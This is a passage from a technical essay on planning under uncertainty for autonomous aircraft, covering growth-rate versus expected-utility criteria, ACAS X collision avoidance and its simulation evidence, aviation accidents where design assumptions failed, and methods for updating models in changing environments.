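Doctor and colleagues also built a case in which maximising growth gives an absurd answer. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides the money by 1,000 each round, so it is certain to leave less than a cent. Process B multiplies the money by 10 each round, except that with probability 0.0001 it divides it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. B has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, but A has the higher average growth rate, because the logarithm of the tiny remainder in B's bad outcome is an enormous negative number. A defender can reply that the growth rate is a criterion for long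 runs, and that B's disaster would almost certainly happen over many thousands of rounds. But a criterion for long runs does not suit an aircraft with a limited service life. The example is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, but an expected-utility theorist can choose another utility function.

Critics and defenders of ergodicity economics exchanged papers in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that any general theory of choice under uncertainty must include psychology, meaning the chooser's preferences. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) reply that the critics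 wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They also say that laboratory experiments have confirmed predictions that differ from those of expected utility theory.

The coin toss shows how both sides can be partly right about uncertainty. After 1,000 rounds at a quarter stake, the growth rate per round is nearly settled, at about 0.6% give or take 0.35%. But that small spread compounds, so about two-thirds of players finish with between 1,500 and 1.7 million. A person choosing a stake might well care about that range, and the growth rate alone doesn't determine how much they should.

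The experiments are also disputed. Meder and colleagues gave subjects 312 choices between gambles that either added to their money or multiplied it, and found that subjects were more cautious when the gambles multiplied. Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each gamble as if it were paid out separately, although subjects received only a final sum based on ten randomly drawn rounds. They add that multiplying gambles are harder to assess, which could make people cautious. How people choose also doesn't determine what an aircraft should maximise. Ford made a related point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum when he asked for a positive justification for using growth as an ethical criterion, beyond its avoidance of paradoxes.

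Engineers who work on risk-sensitive control also use utility functions. They usually pass the return through an exponential function with a parameter for risk aversion, so that bad outcomes count for more than good ones of the same size. The designer can set the parameter to suit the mission, and the method doesn't require an infinitely long run. Baumann and colleagues object that the exponential suits only returns that grow ever more slowly. In their coin-toss tests, agents trained with its risk-averse settings always learned to stake nothing, which avoids ruin but gives up all growth. The objection holds for this function in this game but not for utility functions in general, since the logarithm that solved the game is also a utility function.

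For a single aircraft, exponential utility works reasonably well. Suppose the delivery operation lasts 100 trips, without discounting, and the ridge has its usual risk of 0.001. The expected total reward is about 951 for the ridge and 800 for the valley. With the utility −exp(−bR), where R is the total reward, the valley is the better choice once b exceeds about 0.004. An owner with b = 0.004 would value an even chance of 500 or nothing at about 142, well below its mean of 250. An owner this averse to risk can therefore have the aircraft take the valley while the planner still maximises an expectation.

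### When the fleet average is the right measure

In a passage that Doctor and colleagues quote, Peters accepts averages over many runs in two cases: when many separate participants will share their results, or when the average also describes how one participant does over time.

An operator with a large fleet is close to the first case. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly the ridge once a day, and their crashes are independent. The operator expects to lose one aircraft a day and earn 9,990 points, and its daily income will rarely differ from that by more than 30. If it can replace each lost aircraft immediately, the ridge beats the valley as long as a replacement costs less than 1,990 points. The expected reward, if it includes the cost of replacements, describes what the operator will receive.

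Sharing changes the coin toss in the same way. If two players stake everything and divide their money equally after every round, their money still shrinks in a typical run, but only by about 0.2% a round. With three players it grows by about 1.6%, and with a very large number it approaches the full 5%. Sharing helps only if the players toss separate coins. If one coin decides for all of them, their money still shrinks by about 5% a round in a typical run. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner show more generally, in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising utility when risks are separate for each individual, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when one risk affects everybody.

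Crashes within a fleet are often correlated, because the aircraft may run the same planning software, carry the same faulty sensor or fly into the same storm. Suppose the daily 0.001 risk on the ridge comes from a software error that would bring down all 1,000 aircraft at once. The expected income on the first day is still 9,990 and the expected loss is still one aircraft, but the operator now has an even chance of losing its whole fleet within 693 days. If crashes were independent, it would replace one aircraft a day on average and keep flying. An operator that looks only at the expected number of losses can't distinguish these situations. It needs the distribution of losses across the fleet, and a utility function or a limit on the worst outcomes to judge that distribution.

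A company with one aircraft can't average its results over a fleet. Over the 100-trip operation, it earns more on the ridge route than on the valley route in about 92% of runs. In most of the rest, it loses its only aircraft before earning what the valley would have paid. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the loss would do to the company. If insurance covers the aircraft and its lost earnings, the insurer pools the risk, and expected reward is again a reasonable guide once the premium is included as a cost. If the loss would bankrupt the company, the planner's reward should give a crash a large negative value instead of 0.

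When an aircraft carries people, the fleet's records still help to estimate the danger of a flight, but the fleet's earnings can't compensate for that danger. Passengers bear the whole loss from a crash, and neither they nor people on the ground get a share of the income from other aircraft's deliveries. Peters's condition that participants share their results therefore fails for both groups. An operator can still calculate an expected number of deaths, but assigning those deaths a monetary value and subtracting it from delivery income involves deciding who may impose risks on whom. Choosing whether to average over time or over a fleet doesn't settle that question.

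## What do collision avoidance systems and flight accidents show?

Aviation already has one large planner built on an MDP. ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision avoidance systems, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers calculated the advice in advance by dynamic programming. As in the delivery problem, the model is stationary and contains a trap, because a collision is final, but the planning horizon is shorter, at less than a minute.

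### The system that ACAS X replaces

Large airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, projects their paths in straight lines and applies a long list of hand-coded rules. It issues a traffic advisory to alert the pilots to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

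*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the main weakness of TCAS to its deterministic model, in which a pilot waits five seconds after an advisory and then responds with a fixed acceleration.

On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb and the crew of a Boeing freighter to descend. The Tupolev's crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the freighter, but its logic didn't allow the reversal. Engineers later added a rule for this situation. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that making the logic robust in general requires redesigning it to assign probabilities to what pilots might do.

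### How ACAS X calculates its advice

The full ACAS X model may need as many as 10 million states, which describe the positions and velocities of the aircraft. Near collisions carry a large penalty and advisories a small one. In 2012, solving the model took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, work through a simplified version with seven state variables. Four describe the vertical situation: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, and the current advisory, including the time left before the pilot responds. The other three are the horizontal distance, the relative horizontal speed and the direction of the relative motion.

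A conflict occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The penalty is 1 for a conflict, 0.001 for a new advisory, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing one. There is a reward of 0.0001 for each second without an advisory. Roughly, then, an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a conflict by at least 0.001.

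The pilot in this version responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to later ones after three. An aircraft without an advisory accelerates up or down at random. If k seconds remain until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, the lowest expected cost is

Jₖ(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

This is backward induction with costs in place of rewards. J₀ is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise.

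The number of seconds remaining is itself uncertain, because either aircraft may turn. The model assumes that advisories affect only vertical motion, so a second table can hold the probability Dₖ of each remaining time for every horizontal situation. In flight, the system combines the two tables:

expected cost of a = Σ Dₖ Jₖ(s, a)

An extra term covers encounters in which the aircraft don't come that close within 39 seconds. Splitting the problem this way reduces the memory needed from more than a terabyte to about 500 megabytes.

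In one simulated encounter, the expected costs after 17 seconds were 0.00928 for descending, 0.00972 for waiting and 0.0113 for climbing, so the system advised a descent. The other aircraft then began to descend faster. Three seconds after the first advisory, the system reversed its advice, and the aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted much earlier and also reversed its advice, but the aircraft passed only 44 feet apart vertically.

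The full version assigns some probability to many different response delays. To handle sensor error, it estimates the state every second as a set of weighted possibilities and uses them to look up the costs of each advisory in a table. The table is computed from an MDP, which assumes the state is known. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier solved POMDPs for sensors with a limited field of view. Their planner kept the collision risk low by manoeuvring somewhat more to make up for what the sensors missed.

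### The evidence from simulation

Mid-air collisions are too rare for operators to compare a new system directly with TCAS. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transports at one per 100 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the new system does no worse, operators would need about 300 million flight hours without a collision.

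The developers therefore relied on an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) used a model derived from nine months of US radar data. They generated millions of encounters and tested each system on the same set. They mainly measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. To count unnecessary alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert.

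| Test | Source of encounters | Result for ACAS X | Result for TCAS | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos | One million from the planning model itself | 2 conflicts | 101 conflicts | 46% fewer |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | Encounter models and recorded radar tracks | Risk ratio 4.8% | Risk ratio 9.0% | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues | Radar-based encounter model; recorded tracks for alerts | Risk ratio 1.48% | Risk ratio 3.60% | 59% fewer |

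The first test is the least informative because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the planner expected. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call for more realistic encounters. The later tests are stronger because they use a separate encounter model. But the risk ratio for TCAS also differs between them, so the figures depend on the simulation as well as the logic. The Air Current, a trade publication, gives more recent figures of 65% fewer nuisance alerts and 20% less collision risk, but doesn't name the study they come from.

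The developers got good results only after repeatedly changing the penalties. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, its advice changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. Over nine rounds of tuning, they brought reversals well below the TCAS level. Dynamic programming had found the best policy for the original penalties, but those penalties allowed advice that a pilot couldn't follow.

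Airlines have no in-service experience with ACAS X that could confirm the simulations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2020, but The Air Current reported in early 2026 that the agency had not yet certified a commercial unit. A European Union (2025) rule lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either the current TCAS logic or ACAS Xa. It took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *European legislation clears aircraft to fly with ACAS Xa collision-avoidance systems*.

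No European operator had deployed the system by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it planned to certify ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, in 2027 and ACAS Xr, for helicopters, around 2029. It expected ACAS Xa to enter service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress sped up the process.

### Why a stationary model can work here

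Traffic patterns, aircraft and pilot training change over years, but very little during the 40 seconds of an encounter. A steady wind moves both aircraft together, so it hardly affects their relative motion. The system also has a narrow task, choosing from a short list of advisories and leaving the rest of the flight to pilots and controllers.

Repeated observation also matters, because the planner gets a new measurement every second and can change its advice, so it doesn't have to predict the other aircraft's exact path. It can also wait for more information. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best policy sometimes delays an alert until one has drifted above the other. This delay surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

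The short horizon limits how far errors can build up, but theory alone doesn't show that the model is accurate enough. If the model assigns 0.001 of the probability to the wrong outcomes at every step, its conflict probability for a given policy can be wrong by up to 0.039 after 39 steps. That is about four times the expected cost of any advisory in the simulated encounter above. The evidence for using a stationary model therefore comes mainly from simulation.

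Over longer periods, the developers can recompute the table, and Kochenderfer and colleagues expected that operators could upload the new one without changing any code. But someone first has to notice that the old table no longer fits. In Aerospace America, Kochenderfer describes autonomy in the real world as "committing to the program that you write before you experience all the variability".

### Where the model is exposed

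The 2012 prototype issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The planning model didn't include these approaches, in which two aircraft fly close together on purpose. The developers later calculated a separate table, ACAS Xo, for them instead of making the general model cover every procedure.

New kinds of traffic are harder to model because there are few records of how they behave. Uncrewed aircraft can climb and turn very differently from airliners, and some drones, gliders and balloons carry no transponder. Reliable Robotics, a company developing uncrewed cargo aircraft, told AIN that it will combine ACAS Xu with a radar that can detect such traffic. Radar can supply a missing position, but the planner still needs probabilities for what the other aircraft will do next. If the planning model and the encounter model both describe past traffic,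 a change in traffic makes both wrong, and simulations may not reveal the problem.

Pilots are a further source of error. The Air Current reports FAA figures from 2025 according to which 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend. Holland and colleagues used a standard model of pilot response. Suppose their risk ratios apply when pilots comply, and that the 30% of advisories that pilots ignore leave the risk unchanged. The ratios then become

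0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0148 ≈ 0.310 for ACAS X, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.036 ≈ 0.325 for TCAS.

The advantage of ACAS X falls from 59% to about 5%. But The Air Current mentions studies in which fewer nuisance alerts made pilots more likely to respond. If compliance with ACAS X rose to 80%, its ratio would fall to about 0.21, 35% below TCAS's. On these assumptions, persuading pilots to follow the advice matters much more than improving the advice.

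Developers also search for failures directly. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe stress tests with encounters more extreme than any in the radar data. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes a more formal method, which calculates the probability of an event over all the paths that a model allows. This method can find rare failures that random sampling misses, but not failures that depend on behaviour outside the model.

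### Accidents in which a fixed assumption failed

None of the aircraft in the accidents below used an MDP planner, so we can't use these accidents to estimate how often such planners fail or to judge whether one would have done better. But in each accident, a condition that the designers expected to hold did not hold in flight.

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It issued no resolution advisory because TCAS suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent, and the aircraft were at about 300 feet, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB),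 the US accident investigator.

The designers chose this limit to reduce nuisance alerts. According to The Air Current, transponders in the 1970s and 1980s couldn't distinguish an aircraft in the air from one waiting on the ground. Transponders improved, but the limit didn't change. ACAS Xa has the same limit, so a better table wouldn't have produced a resolution advisory either.

In NTSB simulations of the accident, lowering the limit for ACAS Xa to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Putting a prototype of ACAS Xr in the helicopter cut it by more than 50%. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports testimony that the prototype would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

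These figures come from a retrospective analysis of one accident and don't account for the drawbacks of lower limits on ordinary flights. An aircraft near the ground may have no room to descend and may be unable to climb quickly enough. The NTSB (2026) therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them. It also recommended ACAS X for all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. TCAS worked as designed, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

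The Air France crash of 2009 shows that whether a state is recoverable depends on who or what has to carry out the recovery. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings disagreed. The design relied on the crew to take over an aircraft that could still fly. According to Aerospace America, the pilots let it stall and apparently never understood what was happening. All 228 people on board died.

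An adaptive controller can also fail when the assumptions behind its design are wrong. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had a control system that adjusted its own gain, or how strongly the control surfaces responded to an error. This was useful because the surfaces have much less effect in thin air than in dense air. The system raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then lowered it. This method assumed that the surfaces could move as fast as the system commanded and that the gain would come down in time.

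On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the control system during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. It entered a spin at about Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into a steep dive, but the control system began a sustained oscillation that kept it from lowering the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke up, and Adams died. NASA's investigators found that distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo also contributed. The aircraft had completed 64 earlier flights with the same adaptive system.

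Helios was a remotely piloted, solar-powered flying wing with a span of about 75 metres. Its wing bent upwards in flight, and its operators expected any extra bending from turbulence to be temporary. For the flight of 26 June 2003, engineers had added heavy fuel-cell equipment, which concentrated the weight at a few points. About 30 minutes after take-off from Kauai, Hawaii, the aircraft met turbulence and its wing stayed sharply bent. The aircraft began to pitch up and down, and the swings in its airspeed roughly doubled with each cycle.

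Such growth leaves little time to recover, since a swing of half a metre per second becomes 16 metres per second after five doublings. Helios exceeded its design speed, parts of the wing's surface tore off, and the aircraft fell into the Pacific. Noll, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap*, found that inadequate analytical methods had led the team to underestimate the new configuration's risk. The old flight records came from an aircraft with a different distribution of weight.

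### Learned controllers in flight

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has worked well in changing winds. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained one for Loon, a company whose balloons provided internet access from the stratosphere (*Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The balloons had no engines, so to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station they had to move up or down into a wind blowing in a useful direction.

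The researchers trained the controller in simulation on historical winds with random variations added. Its input included estimates of the wind at different heights and their uncertainty. The policy was stationary even though the wind was not, because the state included much of what changed. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons near the station more of the time than Loon's previous algorithm did.

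Most navigation errors also caused only delay, because a balloon that drifted out of range could often use another wind to return. The experiment is good evidence that a learned policy can cope with winds that resemble those in its training data, but it provides little evidence about rare errors that destroy an aircraft.

Drone racing has a shorter time horizon and many more crashes. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi, according to the university. A neural network trained in simulation controlled the drone's motors directly. The race tested fast control on a known type of course. A team that crashes loses a drone and perhaps the race, so it can take risks that an operator carrying passengers can't.

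The balloon and the racing drone used policies fixed before take-off. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project instead tested software that builds its model of the aircraft during flight. Around 2017, at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia, researchers deliberately put a model aeroplane into an unstable motion. The software had no aerodynamic model of the aeroplane in advance, but it levelled the aeroplane off after less than two seconds of pitching up and down. Aerospace America reports that, according to the organisers, a human pilot had tried to do the same by remote control moments earlier and failed. This single recovery by a small, uncrewed aircraft shows that such learning can be fast enough, but it doesn't show how often it would fail.

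## Can an aircraft keep its model up to date in flight?

Learn-to-Fly's software could build a model within seconds because every moment of flight data contains information about how an aeroplane responds to its controls. Crash risk is much harder to track, because at a risk of 0.01 per flight, 99 flights out of 100 end without a crash, just as they would if there were no risk. In-flight updating therefore works fairly well for wind, drag and control response, but badly for the rare events on which the choice between the ridge and the valley depends.

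### How much old data to keep

The simplest way for a planner to follow a changing environment is to discard old data. A sliding-window planner keeps only the latest W records and estimates the probability of each outcome by its frequency among them.

A short window gives noisy estimates and a long one gives outdated estimates. If the loss probability is p, the frequency of losses over W flights typically misses the true average by about √(p/W). If the probability also drifts by up to d per flight, the oldest record is wrong by up to dW, so drift can't shift the average by more than that. Together this gives roughly

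error ≈ √(p/W) + dW

which is smallest at W = (√p / 2d)^(2/3).

For a loss probability near 0.01 that drifts by 0.0001 per flight, the best window is 500^(2/3), or about 63 flights. The noise is then about 0.013 and the drift adds 0.006, for a total error of 0.019, nearly twice the probability the operator wants to estimate. This total somewhat overstates the error, because the average record in the window is only half as old as the oldest. Counting the drift as dW/2 gives a best window of 100 flights and an error of 0.015, which is still too large for a choice that depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.0025.

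The error shrinks only with the cube root of the drift, so halving the error requires the environment to change eight times more slowly. Sharing records across a fleet has the same effect as slower drift. If the risk is about 0.01 per flight, and 1,000 aircraft each make one flight while it moves by 0.0001, the best window is about 6,300 flights. The error then falls to 0.0019, but the window includes about 63 crashes.

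Quantities that an aircraft measures continuously are much easier to track. Suppose a wind sensor takes one reading a second with a typical error of 1 m/s, and the wind drifts by 0.001 m/s each second. With the sensor's error in place of √p, the formula again gives a window of 63, now in seconds instead of flights, and the estimate's error is only 0.19 m/s. That is accurate enough for a drone to plan its trip home in a 5 m/s wind.

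Rastgoftar, Ni and Atkins (2017), in *Nonlinear System Finite-Time Output Reachability for Flight Control given Uncertain Airspeed*, designed a flight controller around such a window. The controller divides the space around the desired flight path into 25 tiles, and at each step the aircraft can stay in its current tile or aim for one of the eight neighbours. It estimates from recent flight data how likely each action is to move the aircraft from one tile to another, then solves the MDP by value iteration. In simulation, a 22.5-kilogram aircraft settled at its target altitude of 2,000 metres in an uncertain wind of about 5 m/s. The transition probabilities for this test came from 200 simulated runs, so the test is better evidence that a coarse MDP can steer an aircraft than that a window can keep up with changing wind.

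### Detecting a change and starting again

A window discards useful records even when nothing has changed. The alternative is to keep all records until they no longer match current conditions, then discard them and start again.

A simple detector for the delivery problem keeps a running score. Suppose the ridge's normal risk is 0.001 and the operator wants to know if it rises to 0.01. A crash is ten times as likely at the higher risk, so each crash adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the score. Each safe flight subtracts 0.009, and the score never drops below 0. The operator raises the alarm when the score reaches 6.9, which means the recent record is about 1,000 times as likely under the higher risk as under the normal one. If the risk does rise to 0.01, the alarm takes about 500 flights and five crashes on average. A single aircraft can never trigger the alarm, because it can't crash more than once.

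*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) combines change detection with learning for environments that change abruptly and then stay fixed for a while. The task is divided into episodes that each start afresh and have the same number of steps. An ordinary learning algorithm runs in most episodes. At regular intervals, the program instead picks actions at random for a whole episode and uses the results only to look for changes. It keeps a separate history of rewards for every combination of state, action and step, and a separate history for each possible next state. If the average in any history shifts significantly, the program clears all the histories and restarts the learning algorithm.

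Probing is necessary because a good learner stops trying actions that seem inferior, and so wouldn't notice if one of them improved. It is also the part least suited to aircraft, because it can involve repeatedly taking a dangerous route. In an episode of 100 delivery trips, random choices would send the aircraft over the ridge about 50 times. With a 0.01 risk of crashing on each crossing, it would have about a 39% chance of crashing during the episode.

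Gerogiannis and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated benchmarks with 50,000 episodes each. In the hardest setting, the environment changed 659 times on average, or once every 76 episodes. The method collected more reward than all the methods it was compared with, including in tests with gradual drift, and needed a millisecond or two of computing per episode. For most of the benchmarks, they built the changing versions themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

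They also re-examined MASTER, an earlier algorithm with the best theoretical guarantee for learners that don't know in advance how often the environment changes. In their simplest experimental settings, its change detector could not respond before about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, or about 460 billion years at one episode per second. They also report an error in the proof of the guarantee and believe the error can't be fixed.

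### Limiting how fast the probabilities can move

Windows and restarts both treat a record as either fully valid or worthless. Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, instead use every record together with a limit on how fast the environment can change. Their method assumes that no transition probability moves by more than ε per time step. It then looks for the history of probabilities that makes the observed events most likely:

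maximise Σ ln Pₜ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), subject to |Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over all past steps. With ε = 0, the solution is the ordinary frequency of each outcome. With no limit, the best fit gives probability 1 to everything that happened and predicts nothing about the next step. For values in between, the problem is convex, so standard software can solve it reliably. The limit ε has to come from earlier study of the causes of change, such as records of how quickly the local wind shifts.

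The method can correct its estimates quickly after some changes. If an outcome becomes certain, then after 1/ε further steps a single new observation is enough for the estimate to be exactly right. An ordinary frequency based on 100 earlier observations could need another 9,900 to come within 0.01 of the true probability.

The method works less well when crashes are rare. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and a fleet's latest flight over the ridge ended in a crash after several hundred safe ones. In the most likely history, the risk stays at 0 until 100 flights ago, then rises at the maximum rate to 0.01. If the following flights are safe, the estimated risk falls, reaching 0 after about 71 of them. At a true risk of 0.001, crashes are 1,000 flights apart on average, so the estimate would be exactly 0 most of the time.

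Ornik and Topcu's simulations mostly test common events, where the method does well. In one test, a robot patrolled a small grid while the effects of its commands gradually reversed over 100 steps, until "north" moved it south. The average error in the estimated probabilities was 0.03, compared with 0.11 for ordinary frequencies, and the robot reached 38 patrol targets in 200 steps instead of 18. When the commands reversed all at once, far faster than the assumed limit, the estimates were fully correct again about 40 steps later. In another test, where the probabilities rose and fell periodically, the average error was 0.06, compared with 0.14 for a sliding window and 0.28 for frequencies over the whole record.

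The test closest to flight simulated a balloon drifting in a turning wind. The wind direction changed by 2 to 4 degrees at each of 240 steps. The largest error in any probability averaged 0.21, about half the ordinary method's 0.40. Setting ε somewhat too low made little difference. That error may be tolerable when forecasting a balloon's drift, but it is 200 times the normal risk on the ridge.

The planner must also decide when to check whether something has changed. Ornik and Topcu add a bonus to the reward of any action whose probabilities are uncertain, either because one new observation would change the estimate a lot or because several estimates fit the data equally well. In a two-state example with a safe action and a variable one, a planner without the bonus eventually stopped trying the variable action and earned 1 per step. With a suitable bonus, it kept checking the variable action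 and earned about 1.15, close to the 1.2 available with perfect knowledge. With too large a bonus, it tried the variable action all the time and earned 0.88. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that nobody has yet derived the right size of bonus or proved that the resulting policy approaches the best one. In the delivery problem, the bonus would encourage the planner to send the aircraft to the ridge when the ridge's risk was most uncertain.

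### Conditions that come back

Restarting is wasteful if the wind over the ridge keeps switching between the same two regimes. A planner that has already learned both only needs to infer which one is current. This is a POMDP in which the regime is the hidden state. To update its belief, the planner first allows for a possible switch since the last trip, then applies Bayes' rule to the latest observation.

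Suppose the wind regime switches with probability 0.02 between trips, and a turbulence measurement identifies the regime correctly 90% of the time. If the aircraft's initial belief that it is windy is 0.10, one rough reading raises that belief to 0.54 and a second raises it to 0.91. Two smooth readings then bring it back to about 0.10. With a crash risk of 0.01 in wind and 0.001 in calm air, one rough reading is enough for the aircraft to choose the valley on its next flight.

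The speed depends on having the right list of regimes, the risk in each, and a good estimate of how often they switch. If a wing is damaged and the list contains only "calm" and "windy", the belief can at best settle on whichever of the two is more like flying with a damaged wing.

A neural network can learn a similar skill without an explicit list. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many different tasks to adjust its behaviour to the recent history in its input while its weights stay fixed. In one version, algorithm distillation, the network trains on complete records of another algorithm learning. It learns to continue such a record, and so reproduces the improvement without further training. Since the weights don't change in flight, engineers can test the same network that will fly, although its behaviour still depends on the history it receives.

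Outdated records are a problem for these networks too. Most evaluations don't show how a system copes with a change partway through, because they measure average reward or performance on new but unchanging tasks. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly a system recovers after a change and how much outdated records harm it. Researchers have no shared standard for reporting such results, so there is little basis yet for comparing these networks with the older methods on a changing aircraft.

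### Adjusting the controls directly

Adaptive control skips the transition probabilities altogether. In model reference adaptive control, engineers specify how the aircraft should ideally respond, and the controller changes its own settings until the real aircraft behaves that way. The version that Puthumanaillam, Mamik and Ornik, in *Online Learning and Planning in Time-Varying Environments*, use for comparison computes the command u from the aircraft's state x and a reference signal r:

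u = K x + K_ref r

The gain K determines how strongly the controls respond to the state, and it changes continuously according to

dK/dt = −Γ ( e xᵀ + βK )

Here e is the actual state minus the ideal one, Γ sets how fast the controller adapts, and β gradually removes the influence of old errors. Suppose x measures how far the aircraft is to the right of its path, and a new crosswind keeps it further right than the ideal state. Then e and x are both positive, K falls, and the controller steers harder to the left.

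This can happen within a fraction of a second and needs no record of crashes. But the controller reacts only to the present error. It may hold an aircraft steady over the ridge in wind that a fixed controller couldn't handle, but it can't determine that the valley is a better route. It also depends on assumptions about the aircraft that can be wrong. In the X-15 accident, the control surfaces could not move as fast as the adaptive system required.

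### An air taxi in simulation

Puthumanaillam and colleagues compared several of these approaches on a simulated air taxi with separate rotors for lift and cruise. They used NASA's GUAM simulator, which models a generic aircraft for urban air mobility. The aircraft had to follow 200 waypoints through a change from hover to forward flight, a climbing right turn and a series of oscillating commands, while gusts pushed its heading off by up to 10 degrees. It had only imperfect sensors to measure its position, altitude and rotation. It earned 10 points for each waypoint and lost 1,000 for a crash.

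Their estimator extends Ornik and Topcu's. It first compresses the sensor data into a few main components and groups similar observations. It then weights each observation by a combination of three scores: how strongly it correlates with later data, how recent it is, and how far it is from its group's average. The recency score is roughly one divided by age, so an observation ten steps old scores about a tenth as much as one from the last step. Finally, it finds the transition probabilities that best fit the weighted observations, with a limit of 0.2 on the change per step. At every step, the planner uses these probabilities to update its belief about the aircraft's state and recomputes its policy.

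The weights are a rule of thumb, and Ornik and Topcu's theorems don't cover them. A correlation can also be negative, and if that made an observation's total weight negative, the program would score models higher for making that observation unlikely.

| Method | What it adapts in flight | Distance before crashing | Mean tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimator with a limit on change | Transition probabilities and policy | 1,834 ft | 0.103 |
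| Model reference adaptive control | Control gains | 1,318 ft | 0.299 |
| Standard POMDP | Belief about the state, in a model assumed fixed | 1,210 ft | 0.302 |
| Robust controller | Nothing | 730 ft | 0.409 |

The new method went 39% further than adaptive control, with about a third of the tracking error. The robust controller, which engineers had tuned in advance for the worst disturbances in a chosen set, lost control first. That result reflects the choice of set as much as robust control itself.

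Each figure comes from a single simulated scenario, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference would remain with other gusts or another route. It is also unclear whether the aircraft completed the course with the new method. Puthumanaillam and colleagues write that the method successfully navigated the disturbances, but they list its 1,834 ft (about 560 metres) as distance travelled before crashing, like the other three figures.

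The simulated disturbance also breaks the estimator's own assumption. Its size at step t is

1 / (1 + e^−(t−5))

which rises from 0.269 at step 4 to 0.5 at step 5 and 0.731 at step 6. Each of those two steps is a change of 0.231, above the stated limit of 0.2. The estimator evidently tolerated this, as Ornik and Topcu's did in their tests with a wrong limit. But the study can't support a guarantee that depends on the limit, and an operator over a real city wouldn't have a formula to check the limit against. The study is an encouraging demonstration, and it leaves open how often such an aircraft would crash.

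### How much reward does change cost?

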